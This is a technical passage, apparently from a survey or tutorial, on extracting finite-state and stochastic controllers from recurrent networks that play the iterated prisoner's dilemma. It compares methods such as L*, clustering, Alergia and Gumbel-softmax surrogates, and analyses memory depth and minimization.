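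The three-state machine that L* proposes conflicts with the single region, which contains both the opening hidden state and the hidden state after D. These belong to different states of the L* machine. The network cooperates after D and defects after DD, as that machine predicts, so the program splits the region. Weiss and colleagues make the first split much finer than later ones, cutting along up to ten entries of the hidden vector, so that the program doesn't accept a small machine too soon.

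The two machines can agree without either matching the network. The program recovered the target exactly in 36 of 54 experiments with randomly generated target machines, but in one it accepted a two-state machine that was a poor match. Every counterexample is genuine because the program has checked it on the network.

### How well query learning works

Weiss and colleagues trained one network on each of the seven Tomita grammars and recovered every grammar in under two seconds. The seven include the two that correspond to prisoner's dilemma strategies and grammar 5, on which one of Koul's bottleneck settings had failed. Weiss's networks had two layers of 100 units and Koul's had 10 units in total, so this is not a controlled comparison.

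Weiss and colleagues ran a harder test on strings of letters and brackets in which every bracket has to be closed. They compared their partition with a simpler substitute for the equivalence query, which tries random strings until the machine and the network disagree. The machines extracted with the partition handled brackets nested eight deep and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. Random strings rarely contain deep nesting, and the machines extracted with them reached a depth of only two or three, with 87% and 94% agreement for the two networks.

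A network that punished only after ten defections in a row would be similarly hard to detect with random play, since only one in 1,024 random ten-move histories would trigger it. But the prisoner's dilemma has so few inputs that a program can try every short history. If the network observes only the partner's moves, there are 65,535 histories of 15 moves or fewer. Trying them all would be a stronger check than random play, although it would still miss a change of strategy in round 50.

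L* works much less well on networks that have only roughly learned a rule. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognize simple email addresses, and it classified every training and test string correctly. Within seconds, their program found that the network also accepted "25.net", which is not an email address. L* kept adding states until it ran out of time, by which point it had built a 134-state machine that did little better than chance on the training strings. This happens because L* treats each of a network's quirks as part of the strategy. For a prisoner's dilemma network, a very large L* machine may mean that the network plays a simple strategy with many small exceptions.

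### Merging histories by their hidden states

Clustering methods record hidden states during play, group nearby ones, and use the recorded updates as transitions between groups, without needing to choose the histories. A common choice is k-means, which sorts the hidden states into a preset number of clusters, k.

If k is too small, the machine can become inconsistent. Suppose the hidden states of a network that plays tit-for-two-tats are grouped into two clusters, one for cooperating and one for defecting. A defection by the partner would sometimes lead from the cooperating cluster back to itself and sometimes to the defecting one, because the cooperating cluster mixes the state in which the partner has just defected once with the state in which it has not. Weiss and colleagues tried k-means with up to 100 clusters on their bracket networks, and the best machines only roughly handled nesting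 to a depth of 3.

Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, avoid fixing the number of states. They arrange the recorded histories in a tree, where each history begins as its own state and branches according to the next observation. They then merge states with the same output if the angle between their hidden vectors is below a threshold. On the seven Tomita grammars, this gave machines of one to four states that agreed with the networks on every test string. Slimi and colleagues warn that a merger can make the machine accept strings that the network rejects, and that too few recordings can cause the opposite error. (Alergia, an older algorithm for players who randomize, merges a similar tree by comparing how often each output occurs.)

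### How histories come to share a state during training

These methods assume that equivalent histories end up close together in the hidden space. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) examines how this happens as a network trains on streaming parity, a task in which it reads a string of 0s and 1s and outputs 0 if it has seen an even number of 1s and 1 if the number is odd.

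This task is equivalent to playing Pavlov, although van Rossem and Saxe do not mention the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an input of 1 means the partner defected, and outputs of 0 and 1 mean cooperate and defect. In the Pavlov table that takes only the partner's move as input, the state stays the same when the partner cooperates and switches when the partner defects. Pavlov therefore cooperates after an even number of partner defections and defects after an odd number. The network learned this standard strategy from correct answers rather than payoffs.

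Van Rossem and Saxe trained the network, which had 100 hidden units, on every string of up to 10 symbols. At each stage of training, they extracted a machine by giving each history its own state and merging histories with the same hidden vector. At first, small random weights gave most histories similar hidden vectors, so the machine had few states and its outputs were random. The machine then grew into a full tree with a separate state for every training string, so the network had in effect memorized the answers. Around the time the training error reached zero, the branches began to merge, and they kept merging until the machine was finite.

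The network's accuracy on longer strings improved abruptly when the machine became finite. A tree of depth 10 does not determine behaviour at step 11, but every transition in a finite machine leads to an existing state, so the machine determines behaviour for strings of any length. The trained network made no errors on strings of up to 10,000 symbols, a thousand times longer than any in training.

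The explanation van Rossem and Saxe give for the mergers is that a network's output changes smoothly with its hidden state. If two nearby hidden states need the same output and one already produces it, moving the other closer reduces the error. Their model treats the hidden vectors as free to move and ignores the details of the architecture. It predicts the final squared distance between the two vectors:

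‖dh‖² = ½A_high + √(¼A_high² + A_low²)

A_low measures how much the correct outputs for two histories differ after the same continuations, and is zero if they never differ. A_high is the initial squared distance minus a term that grows with the number of continuations the two histories share in the training data. The final distance is zero only if A_low is zero and A_high is negative, so two histories merge only if their correct outputs match after every shared continuation in the data. All 103,460 pairs that merged in the experiment met this condition.

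The model also predicts that histories merge only if there is enough training data and the initial weights are small enough, and that long histories merge more readily than short ones. A network that has learned Pavlov may therefore keep separate hidden states for the first few rounds even though it plays the same way from each of them. These would appear as extra states in the extracted machine until minimization removed them.

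Training on payoffs may not produce such a tidy result. The parity network was trained on every short string with its correct answers. A network that learns by playing is trained mostly on the histories that its own strategy and its partners produce, so two equivalent histories may share few continuations, which would make training less likely to merge them.

### Choosing the distance automatically and sharpening the transitions

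Clustering usually requires someone to choose how close two hidden states must be to count as one. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) used a consistency check to set this threshold. They trained small recurrent controllers to add, multiply and simulate Turing machines on an unlimited grid of symbols. The controllers learned from recordings of an expert program's visible actions, without access to its internal states.

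To extract a machine, Papazov and colleagues record hidden states on random inputs and link any two within distance ε of each other. Each group of linked hidden states becomes a machine state. If the same input leads from one state to several, the program tries to merge the destinations. If a merger creates a contradiction, the program halves ε and starts again. The finished machine reproduces all the recorded runs, but transitions that did not occur in those runs remain undefined. In one example, the machine stopped changing after 23 runs.

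Another method builds the machine into the network's weights. Each input symbol has its own matrix, and each column of that matrix gives the probabilities of moving from one state to each possible next state. Further training adds a penalty of 1 − ‖p‖² for each column p, which is zero only when one probability is 1 and the rest are 0. A column of (0.6, 0.4) has a penalty of 0.48, while (0.99, 0.01) has a penalty of about 0.02. As the penalty's weight increases, the probabilities approach 0 or 1, and the program then uses the largest entry in each column to choose the next state. For tit-for-two-tats, the network could use two 3 × 3 matrices, one for each partner move.

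Papazov and colleagues prove that eight machines extracted by these two routes perform their tasks correctly on every valid input. Good performance on short inputs would not have shown this. For example, they constructed a 14-state machine for binary addition that matches the 11-state expert on all numbers of up to three digits, the lengths used in training, but stops too early on longer ones.

The proofs extend to the network only under further assumptions. For machines built by linking hidden states, every future run of the network must follow the extracted transitions. For machines read from the matrices, the hidden state must always stay close enough to a single machine state for the correct action to keep the highest score. Papazov and colleagues support both assumptions with experiments but do not prove them.

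### When only recordings are available

L* normally needs a network it can query, but sometimes researchers have only records of the network's behaviour. In *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026) adapted L* to recorded demonstrations of robot tasks. They grouped camera images and joint positions into a small set of symbols, then trained a recurrent network to summarize each history as a vector. Histories whose vectors point in nearly the same direction count as the same state.

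In place of a membership query, a program looks up every recorded moment that resembles a given history and collects the actions and histories that followed. In place of an equivalence query, it checks whether the machine can account for recordings the program has not used. If the machine cannot account for one, the program adds the histories leading up to the failure as new states. The machine's transitions have probabilities because similar moments in the recordings may have different outcomes.

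The complete controller performed about as well as the policy it came from. It stacked cubes in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 98.3% for the original, and inserted pegs in 85.6%, compared with 86.7%. However, the machine supplied only a rough action, which a second network corrected, so these scores don't show that the machine alone describes the policy. The machine's states also came from a recurrent network that Pan and colleagues trained for the purpose, and they may not correspond to anything in the original policy's memory.

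The main risk for the prisoner's dilemma is again that the records lack informative histories. If they contain only mutual cooperation, a one-state machine that always cooperates would pass every check against held-out games.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Access it needs | Changes to the network | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| QBN | Hidden states and the ability to run the network | Inserts a bottleneck, often followed by fine-tuning | A complete table, before minimization, matches the modified network |
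| L* with a partition (Weiss and colleagues) | Replies to chosen histories, and hidden states to search for counterexamples | None | No more states than the network's behaviour requires, but possibly too few |
| Clustering with k-means | Recorded hidden states | None | None |
| Linking nearby hidden states (Papazov and colleagues) | Recorded hidden states | None | Reproduces the recorded runs |
| Sharpened transition matrices (Papazov and colleagues) | The weights of a specially designed network | Further training | Matches the sharpened network if its hidden states stay close to single machine states |
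| L* on recordings (Pan and colleagues) | Recorded observations and actions | None, but needs a separate recurrent network | Accounts for the held-out recordings within a tolerance |

L* is a natural first choice for a small network that researchers can run freely. The game has few inputs, each query takes very little compute, and querying doesn't change the network. But L* defines its states entirely by the network's moves, so it would miss anything in the hidden state that never affects play, such as an unused count of the partner's defections. Clustering the hidden states could reveal the count, as long as researchers examine the resulting machine before minimizing it.

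## Random play and memory that is not finite

The machines described so far make one fixed move in each state and have only a few states. A network trained on payoffs outputs a probability for each move, which may be far from both 0 and 1, and its hidden state may contain a running total that keeps changing for as long as the game lasts.

### Generous tit-for-tat

Generous tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and whenever its partner has just cooperated. After a defection, it still cooperates with probability g. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the standard formula for g, where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (5), R is for mutual cooperation (3), P is for mutual defection (1) and S is for cooperating against a defector (0):

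g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = min{1/3, 1/2} = 1/3

Each term limits how forgiving the player can be before defection pays. A partner who defects once and then cooperates again gains 2 in the first round. In the next round the partner loses 3 if the player retaliates, which has probability 1 − g. The defection is unprofitable as long as 3(1 − g) is at least 2, so g can be at most 1/3. A partner who always defects averages 5g + (1 − g), which stays at or below 3 if g is at most 1/2. (Both calculations ignore discounting.)

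The strategy forgives to avoid cycles of defection when it plays against itself, as Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments* explains. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting forever and average 2.5 points each per round. Two generous players have a 1/3 chance of ending the cycle in each round, so an accidental defection leads to two retaliatory defections on average.

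Suppose a network has learned this strategy and a researcher extracts a Moore machine from it. The table that Koul and colleagues build keeps only the action selected in each state, and L* records only the more probable move. After the partner defects, the more probable move is D, with probability 2/3, so the extracted machine is plain tit-for-tat, without the forgiveness. The error is easy to miss because, if the partner defects in 5% of rounds, the machine and the network still make the same move about 98% of the time.

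A forgiveness probability of 0.49 gives the same table as a probability of 0, while 0.51 gives a machine that always cooperates. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) studies a version of the game in which cooperating reduces a player's payoff by c and increases the partner's by b. In this version, generous tit-for-tat forgives with probability of about 1 − c/b. If b is four times c, that is about 3/4, so the extracted machine would always cooperate. Any defector could exploit it, although defecting against the original strategy doesn't increase a player's payoff.

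Wolfe and Plotkin also found that learning from payoffs can produce random play. Each of their 2,500 simulated players had one probability of cooperating after cooperation and another after defection, and adjusted both by gradient ascent on its own payoffs. The population ended up always defecting when everyone learned at the same rate, but approached generous tit-for-tat when learning rates varied. These players were pairs of probabilities rather than recurrent networks, so the result is only indirect evidence about what a network would learn.

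Randomness can also be left over from training. Hudák and colleagues add a small bonus for unpredictable play so that their networks keep exploring. To check whether the randomness matters, a researcher can make the network always choose its most probable move and see whether its payoff changes. In preliminary tests by Hudák and colleagues, policies did best when they continued to choose at random.

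### Stochastic controllers

The obvious remedy is to put the probabilities in the table. Hudák and colleagues use stochastic finite-state controllers, which consist of a finite set of memory nodes, a starting node and two functions:

- δ(a | n, z) is the probability of action a at node n after observation z;
- η(n′ | n, z) is the probability that the next node is n′.

This is a Mealy machine with random outputs and transitions. Generous tit-for-tat needs only one node and cooperates with probability 1 after the opponent plays C and 1/3 after D.

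A deterministic machine can only approximate this. A five-state Moore machine could count the partner's defections and forgive every third one, but the partner could predict which. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, 2011) cites a 1994 result that in some planning problems a stochastic controller outperforms every deterministic controller of the same size. According to *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011), this advantage appears most often when the controller has few states. *Strategy Synthesis for Multi-dimensional Quantitative Objectives* (2012) describes a game with two separate payoffs in which choosing at random gives an expected 1 of each, which no deterministic strategy can achieve even with infinite memory.

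Random transitions can also replace a great deal of memory. Imagine a player who starts by defecting and then tosses a coin each round to decide whether to repeat its own last move or copy its partner's. Two nodes are enough for this. The player's probability of cooperating, p, follows a simple rule:

p ← (p + x)/2, where x is 1 if the partner cooperated and 0 if it defected

After n rounds, each of the 2^n possible partner histories gives a different value of p. A recurrent policy could follow the same rule by storing p in its hidden state. Because its memory update is deterministic, a machine that copied its memory exactly would need a separate state for every value of p. The coin-tossing two-node controller gives the right probability after every partner history, but it tends to make longer runs of the same move than a network that draws each move independently.

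This is a version of an example Michael Rabin gave when he introduced probabilistic automata in 1963. Fijalkow (2019), in *Lower bounds for the state complexity of probabilistic languages*, adds one input symbol and one transition to Rabin's automaton. Even deciding whether the probability is above 1/2 then takes a number of deterministic states that grows exponentially with the length of the input. So a deterministic machine that records only the most probable move of a small random machine can be huge.

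### Rules that count

Some deterministic strategies also cannot be represented by a finite-state machine. Go By Majority cooperates as long as its partner has cooperated at least as often as it has defected. Gail Grisell entered it in Robert Axelrod's second computer tournament for this game, where it came 23rd. Axelrod-Python's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.gobymajority* lists its memory depth as infinite.

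The player needs to remember only one number, the partner's cooperations minus its defections, but that number has no upper limit. If the partner has cooperated 10 times, it must defect 11 times in a row to make the player defect, and if it has cooperated 11 times, it must defect 12 times. The two histories therefore need separate states, as does every longer run of cooperation.

In a game of fixed length, some of these differences never matter, because the game ends before they can affect a move. A Moore machine that follows the majority rule correctly in every game of T rounds needs exactly T states, so a 200-round game requires 200 states. That is a small number for a rule that no finite machine can reproduce. Fijalkow cites a theorem of Richard Karp's that the number of states such a rule reaches within n observations grows at least in proportion to n, because if histories of some length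 lead to no new states, longer ones can't either.

Axelrod-Python also includes versions of the majority rule that consider only the last 5, 10, 20 or 40 rounds. These are finite but can still be large, because the player has to know which move will drop out of the window next. There are about a trillion possible records of 40 moves, though some would merge. A counter that stops at +20 and −20 needs only 41 states, and it follows the original rule exactly unless the balance goes past either limit. *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (2026) makes the same point about planning problems, where a summary that the controller updates at each step can do better than a sliding window with the same amount of memory, because the window keeps the most recent observations rather than the most relevant ones.

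Other strategies keep different totals. Gradual responds to the partner's nth defection with n defections, followed by two cooperative moves. Longterm TFT, from *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), is meant for games in which noise sometimes changes a move. It counts how often the partner has defected after the player cooperated and compares this with the number that noise would explain. If noise affects 5% of moves and the player has cooperated 100 times, noise alone would produce about 5 such defections, and 8 would be 1.4 standard deviations above that. A small set of states is poorly suited to tracking evidence that builds up by degrees, which a vector of real numbers can represent well.

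Extraction would still produce a finite table from a network that counts, because the recorded games are finite. If the extracted machine keeps gaining states as the recorded games get longer, the network may be counting.

### Merging by statistical test

Exact minimization works poorly once a table contains estimated probabilities. Two states with forgiveness probabilities of 0.33 and 0.34 would not merge, even if the difference were only sampling error. Alergia, one of the two methods Hudák and colleagues use to extract stochastic controllers, merges states unless a statistical test finds a difference.

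1. Arrange the recorded games in a tree with one node for each history of observations and actions.
2. For a pair of nodes, compare how often the network chose each action. Then make the same comparison after every continuation that both nodes share.
3. Merge the two nodes if none of the tests finds a significant difference.
4. When no more merges are possible, estimate the controller's probabilities from the combined counts.

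Hudák and colleagues use a chi-squared test to decide whether two histories can merge. Suppose a network that plays generous tit-for-tat cooperated 35 times out of 100 after the partner history D and 31 times out of 100 after CD. The chi-squared statistic is 0.36, well below the usual cutoff of 3.84, so the two histories can merge. If the network cooperated 100 times out of 100 after C, the statistic for C and D is about 96, so C stays separate from D.

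With little data, the test also merges histories that should stay separate. If the network always cooperates after one history but defects 30% of the time after another, a sample might show it cooperating 10 times out of 10 after the first and 7 times out of 10 after the second. The statistic would then be about 3.5, and the test would merge the two. Rare histories, such as those with several defections in a row, are the most likely to be merged by mistake.

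The strictness of the test therefore affects the size of the machine. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (2012) tries several settings and keeps the one with the best score on a measure that rewards fit and penalizes size. With unlimited data, Alergia finds the correct structure if the network's behaviour comes from a finite controller, but no finite controller implements the majority rule. According to *Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes using Baum-Welch algorithm (Extended)* (2021), if random transitions make the true model non-deterministic, the algorithm learns only a deterministic approximation, which often has more states.

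### The Gumbel-softmax network

Hudák and colleagues' other method trains a second network, the surrogate, to imitate the first network's recorded actions. They designed the surrogate, which they call a self-interpretable Gumbel-softmax network (SIG), to fix three faults in quantized bottleneck networks (QBNs). Two were mentioned earlier, the exponential growth in possible codes and the biased gradients. The third is that QBNs cannot update their memory at random.

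The surrogate's memory is a vector with one entry per memory node, and the researcher chooses the maximum number of nodes in advance. At each step, the surrogate takes the observation and the memory vector and produces a probability for each action and a score pᵢ for each possible next node. Choosing a node at random from these scores would block the gradient, so the surrogate computes a smooth approximation:

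y = softmax((p + g)/τ)

Here g is a vector of random draws from the Gumbel distribution. Picking the node with the largest pᵢ + gᵢ would select each node with the probability that softmax(p) gives it. The softmax replaces that single choice with weights spread over the nodes, and the temperature τ controls how widely they are spread. If two nodes have scores of 1.0 and 0.2 after the noise is added, y is about (0.69, 0.31) at τ = 1 and (0.9997, 0.0003) at τ = 0.1. Training gradually lowers τ, so the memory vector ends up close to a choice of one node. The vector is never exactly discrete during training, but the final controller's memory is discrete, so the two can behave slightly differently.

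A program then fills in the controller's table from the trained surrogate as described earlier, but records probabilities instead of single moves and transitions.

Both methods use only the original network's observations and actions, so the controller's nodes need not correspond to anything in the network's hidden state. Hudák and colleagues also discourage the surrogate from using memory. They make it larger than the original so that it can represent more of the policy without memory, and randomly switch off parts of the recurrent layer during training. A small controller therefore shows that little memory is enough to imitate the network, though the network itself may store much more.

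### How close the controllers came

Hudák and colleagues tested both methods on planning tasks, such as finding a way through a maze or evading a pursuer, but not on the prisoner's dilemma. The table gives averages over ten runs. The first four rows are expected rewards and the last three are probabilities of reaching a target, so higher is better in every row. The network's values come from simulation, and the controllers' values are exact.

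| Task | Original network | Alergia controller | Alergia nodes | SIG controller, 3 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 20 | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | −48.17 | −51.49 | 6 | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | −7.36 | −8.07 | 5 | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | −12.56 | −13.76 | 11 | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 6 | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 4 | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 5 | 0.58 |

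The three-node controllers came within 5% of the network's value on all seven tasks, but matching the network does not guarantee a good policy. On rocks-16, a conventional solver scored −36.91, far better than the network and both controllers.

These results also give little reason to expect that three nodes would be enough in the prisoner's dilemma. The evade task has about 158,000 possible observations, and the controller can respond differently to each one at every node, so a three-node table can have over 470,000 rows. Much of what the controller needs to know may already be in the current observation. A prisoner's dilemma network that sees only its partner's last move has two possible observations, so a three-node controller would have just six rows, and the node would have to store everything else about the past.

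### What the continuous-memory control shows

The controllers did less well on some harder problems, in which one policy has to handle a family of related tasks and is scored by its value on the worst of them. In the avoid-large family, which has 7,056 variants, the gap between the network and the extracted controller widened as the network improved. Either the surrogate was failing to learn from the recordings, or its memory was too small.

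To find out which, Hudák and colleagues removed the surrogate's discrete layers and let it pass its continuous hidden state from step to step. Its performance then matched the original network's, so the recordings contained enough information and a surrogate of this kind could learn from them. Hudák and colleagues conclude that the memory limit caused the gap.

That limit was ten nodes, of which the final controllers used 8.8 on average. Hudák and colleagues did not report trying 50 or 100 nodes on this family, so the control measures the performance lost by having at most ten nodes, not by having finite memory in general. Removing the discrete layers also removed the Gumbel noise, and its removal may have made training easier, so the memory limit may not account for the whole gap. They ran the control on only one family and did not check whether continuous memory would close a similar gap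 in another, moving-obstacles.

*Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* defines the unavoidable loss from finite memory as the difference between the best possible value and the best value achievable with a controller that has 2^B memory states. Imitation training may not find the best controller of a given size, so the gap in Hudák's experiment could be larger than the loss from the memory limit alone.

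A version of this control for the prisoner's dilemma would train surrogates with 1, 2, 4, 8 and more nodes, plus one with continuous memory, and look for the size at which the gap closes. One node should be enough for a network that plays generous tit-for-tat. For a network that follows the majority rule, the number needed should keep rising as games get longer.

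## What it means for a machine to remember a partner's defection

The number of states in an extracted machine limits how much it can remember, but machines with the same number of states can remember different things. A two-state machine can track the partner's last move (tit-for-tat), whether the partner has ever defected (grim trigger), or whether the partner has defected an odd number of times (Pavlov). To tell these apart, a researcher needs a definition of memory that can be checked against the transition table.

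### The definition

A machine remembers a partner's defection if replacing that defection with cooperation, while keeping the rest of the partner's history the same, would lead to a state from which the machine responds differently to some sequence of further partner moves. After that sequence, the machine would cooperate in one case and defect in the other. The sequence can be empty, in which case the machine's next move already differs.

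Tit-for-two-tats, for example, cooperates whether the partner's first two moves are CC or CD. If the partner then defects, the machine cooperates after CCD but defects after CDD, so it remembered the round-2 defection. If the partner cooperates in round 3 instead, the machine forgets that defection, because CCC and CDC lead to the same state and no continuation can separate them.

Game theorists count states by the same test. Phelan and Skrzypacz (2015), in *Recall and private monitoring*, treat two states that prescribe the same move now as distinct only if their moves differ after some later history. Kalai and Stanford (1988), in *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games*, define a strategy's complexity as the number of distinct strategies it induces for the rest of the game, which equals the number of states in the smallest machine that plays it. Tit-for-tat induces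 two strategies, ordinary tit-for-tat after the partner cooperates and a version that opens with D after the partner defects.

In a machine with m states, the search for a separating continuation never needs to go beyond m − 2 moves, provided that some states cooperate and others defect. Minimization starts with these two groups, and looking one move further ahead either splits a group or shows that no more splits will occur. The machine can have at most m groups, so minimization takes at most m − 2 rounds of splitting. For a ten-state machine, the search covers at most 511 continuations of up to eight moves.

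The definition concerns one defection in one history, so whether grim trigger remembers a defection depends on the partner's other moves. After CDCC, changing the D to a C would put the machine back in its cooperating state, so it remembers the defection. After CDCD, changing either defection alone makes no difference, because the other still keeps the machine in its defecting state. Grim trigger's state records whether the partner has ever defected, but not when or how often. The version of Pavlov that observes only the partner's moves remembers every defection, because changing any one of them switches its state, however long ago it happened. Changing two switches the state back again, so Pavlov can't distinguish two defections from none.

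What a player remembers about a defection can matter as much as how long it remembers. Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, simulated evolving populations whose strategies depended on the partner's last one, two or three moves. Longer memory increased cooperation if the strategies could respond to the order of those moves, but not if they could respond only to the number of cooperative moves.

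### Observed, stored and used

A network can have information about a defection without remembering it in this sense. It helps to keep three statements apart.

- The defection is present in the observation. The network is receiving the partner's last move as input, and that move was D.
- The state stores the defection. If the partner had cooperated in that round instead, the machine would now be in a different state.
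- A later move uses the defection. If the partner had cooperated in that round instead, that later move would be different.

A machine remembers a partner's defection only if its state stores the defection and, in at least one possible continuation of the game, that stored information affects a later move. A network that counts the partner's defections but never acts on the count does not remember them in this sense. When tit-for-two-tats plays a partner who never defects twice in a row, it remembers each defection for one round, because a second defection in that round would make it retaliate. The second defection never comes, so records of those games would look like unconditional cooperation.

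The distinction matters because trained networks can store information and still make poor use of it. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, studied this on tasks other than the prisoner's dilemma. In each task, a known finite-state machine reads a sequence of symbols, about half chosen by the network and the rest by chance. The network sees the symbols but not the machine's state, and it receives a reward at the end if the machine finishes in an accepting state. Allchin then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the machine's current state from the network's internal activity.

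If a probe can read a past defection from a network's hidden state, the network has stored it, but its moves may not depend on it. Testing whether they do requires comparing moves or intervening on the hidden state. In one task, where the sequence had to end in 1000, the probe was 62 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common state, but the network earned only 41% of the best achievable reward.

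### What each observation does to the state

In tit-for-tat, as in Koul's Amnesia task, the next state depends only on the current observation, not on the previous state. A network that receives the partner's last move as input therefore needs no memory beyond that input to play tit-for-tat.

For the other three strategies, the next state also depends on the previous state. The last column of the table assumes that the partner defects while the machine is in state 0.

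| Strategy | Effect of C on the state | Effect of D on the state | The machine forgets the defection after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | All states go to 0 | All states go to 1 | Any further move |
| Tit-for-two-tats | All states go to 0 | 0 goes to 1; 1 and 2 go to 2 | One cooperation or two more defections |
| Grim trigger | No change | Both states go to 1 | Another defection |
| Pavlov | No change | 0 and 1 swap | Never |

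When an observation leads from two different states to the same one, the machine forgets which of the two it was in. No observation does this in Pavlov's table, which may make Pavlov's kind of memory harder to learn from rewards. Three of these strategies each closely resemble one of Allchin's tasks. One task depends on the last symbol, as tit-for-tat does. Another requires the network to set a switch once and hold it, as grim trigger does. A third depends on whether the number of 1s is even or odd, as Pavlov does if 1 stands for a defection.

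Networks trained with PPO solved the switch task and earned 97% of the best achievable reward on the last-symbol task. On the even-or-odd task, they earned about 80%, compared with 67% for random play, but these networks trained on half as many episodes. Networks trained on the even-or-odd task with a weaker algorithm did no better than random play, even after five times the usual training.

Allchin also generated 153 random machines and trained networks on each. In 103 of them, as in Pavlov, no symbol leads from two different states to the same next state. The probe failed to recover the state adequately for 86 of these 103 machines, compared with 20 of the other 50. The proposed explanation is that a single random symbol makes even and odd totals equally likely, so the final reward carries no information about whether an earlier choice was good. This may be less of a problem in the prisoner's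 dilemma, where players receive a payoff every round. Van Rossem and Saxe's networks learned the same even-or-odd rule perfectly, but they learned from correct answers rather than rewards.

### Memory depth

Gaffney and colleagues define a strategy's memory depth as the smallest n for which the strategy would play the same way given only both players' moves in the last n rounds. Tit-for-tat has depth 1 and tit-for-two-tats has depth 2. If no finite number of rounds is enough, the depth is infinite.

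The corresponding term in economics is bounded recall. In *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring*, Mailath and Olszewski (2008) say that a strategy has bounded recall of length L if it plays the same way after any two equally long histories that agree in the last L rounds. In a transition table, this means that any given sequence of L observations leads to the same state from every state the machine could have been in during the round when the sequence began. Because the definition compares only histories of equal length, it allows strategies that depend on the round number. For example, a player who alternates between C and D regardless of the partner has recall of length zero, because the round number alone determines the move.

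If the partner's moves are the only observations, each move either merges a two-state machine's states, by sending both to the same one, or keeps them apart, by leaving them unchanged or swapping them. If C keeps them apart, the machine could still be in either state after a run of cooperation of any length, so its depth is infinite. The same is true of D. The depth is finite only if both C and D merge the states, as they do in tit-for-tat. Grim trigger and Pavlov have infinite depth because C leaves both of their states unchanged.

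Phelan and Skrzypacz prove more generally that a machine with m distinct states either has infinite recall or needs at most the last m − 1 rounds. Tit-for-two-tats reaches this limit, with three states and a depth of 2.

The answer changes if players can also see their own past moves and never make mistakes, because a grim-trigger player's last move then shows whether the partner had defected before that round. If the player defected, the partner must have defected earlier. If the player cooperated, the partner had not yet defected, and the player only needs to check the partner's latest move.

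| Strategy | Depth on the partner's moves alone | Depth on both players' moves, without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 2 | 2 |
| Grim trigger | Infinite | 1 |
| Pavlov | Infinite | 1 |

If a player using grim trigger sometimes defects by accident, its own defection in the last round no longer proves that the partner ever defected, so it has to check the whole history. This explains why the strategy has two different reported memory depths. The Axelrod library, which calls it Grudger, lists its depth as infinite, and the code checks whether the partner has defected in any earlier round. The algorithm that Gaffney and colleagues wrote for the same library gives a depth of 1.

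The middle column of the table applies to networks like Crayton's, which receive the partner's last move and a first-round flag. These networks don't receive their own last move, so one that plays grim trigger has to record the partner's first defection in its hidden state and keep that record for the rest of the game.

### Calculating memory depth

The algorithm works on Mealy machines. It searches for situations in which the visible moves leave the machine's state uncertain, then checks how long the uncertainty can last.

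1. Delete the states that the machine can't reach. For each remaining state, list every combination of the player's own move on the way into the state and the partner's move that comes next. Gaffney and colleagues call each combination, together with its state, a memit.
2. Pair up memits that have the same two moves but different states. In each pair, the moves don't reveal which state the machine is in.
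3. Draw an arrow from one pair to another if play can continue from the first to the second, so that the state remains uncertain for another round.
4. Pick out the pairs whose two states reply differently to at least one partner move, and find the longest chain of arrows that ends in such a pair. The depth is the number of pairs in the chain plus one. If the chain can include a loop, the depth is infinite.

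If step 2 produces no pairs, the depth is 0 for a machine that always makes the same move and 1 for any other machine.

Tit-for-two-tats has two states as a Mealy machine. It is in state B if the partner's second-to-last move was D, and in state A otherwise.

| State | Reply and next state if the partner's latest move is C | Reply and next state if it is D |
|---|---|---|
| A | C, then A | C, then B |
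| B | C, then A | D, then B |

The player may have cooperated on the way into either state, so its own C doesn't reveal which one it is in, and the player replies to a defection differently in A than in B. The uncertainty lasts only one round, because from either state a cooperation by the partner leads to A and a defection leads to B. The longest chain therefore contains one pair, and the depth is 2.

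For grim trigger, the player always cooperates when entering one state and always defects when entering the other. There are no pairs, so the depth is 1.

Gaffney and colleagues also give a two-state machine that has infinite depth even though the player can see its own moves. One state always cooperates, and the other copies the partner's latest move. The machine switches states every time the partner cooperates. Both states produce the same moves during a long run of mutual cooperation, so only someone who has followed the game from the start can tell how the machine will respond to a defection. In the algorithm, this pair of states has an arrow to itself.

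The algorithm's running time grows at most as the fourth power of the number of states. A simpler method that traces histories backwards may need a tree whose size is exponential in the square of the number of states, and it can't easily detect infinite depth.

When Gaffney and colleagues applied the algorithm to 17 finite-state strategies in the Axelrod library, 13 had infinite depth, including all four two-state machines. One of the four-state machines had a depth of only 3. A small extracted machine may therefore depend on much earlier rounds than a larger one, which may depend only on the last few.

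### What minimization discards

The definition of memory also shows what minimization removes. The four-code machine that reduced to tit-for-tat, with its codes now labelled a to d, illustrates this.

| Code | When it occurs | Move | Next code if partner plays C | Next code if partner plays D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | At the start | C | b | c |
| b | After a cooperation | C | b | c |
| c | After one defection | D | b | d |
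| d | After two or more defections in a row | D | b | d |

Minimization merges a with b and c with d, because the two codes in each pair produce the same move and lead to the same next code after each observation.

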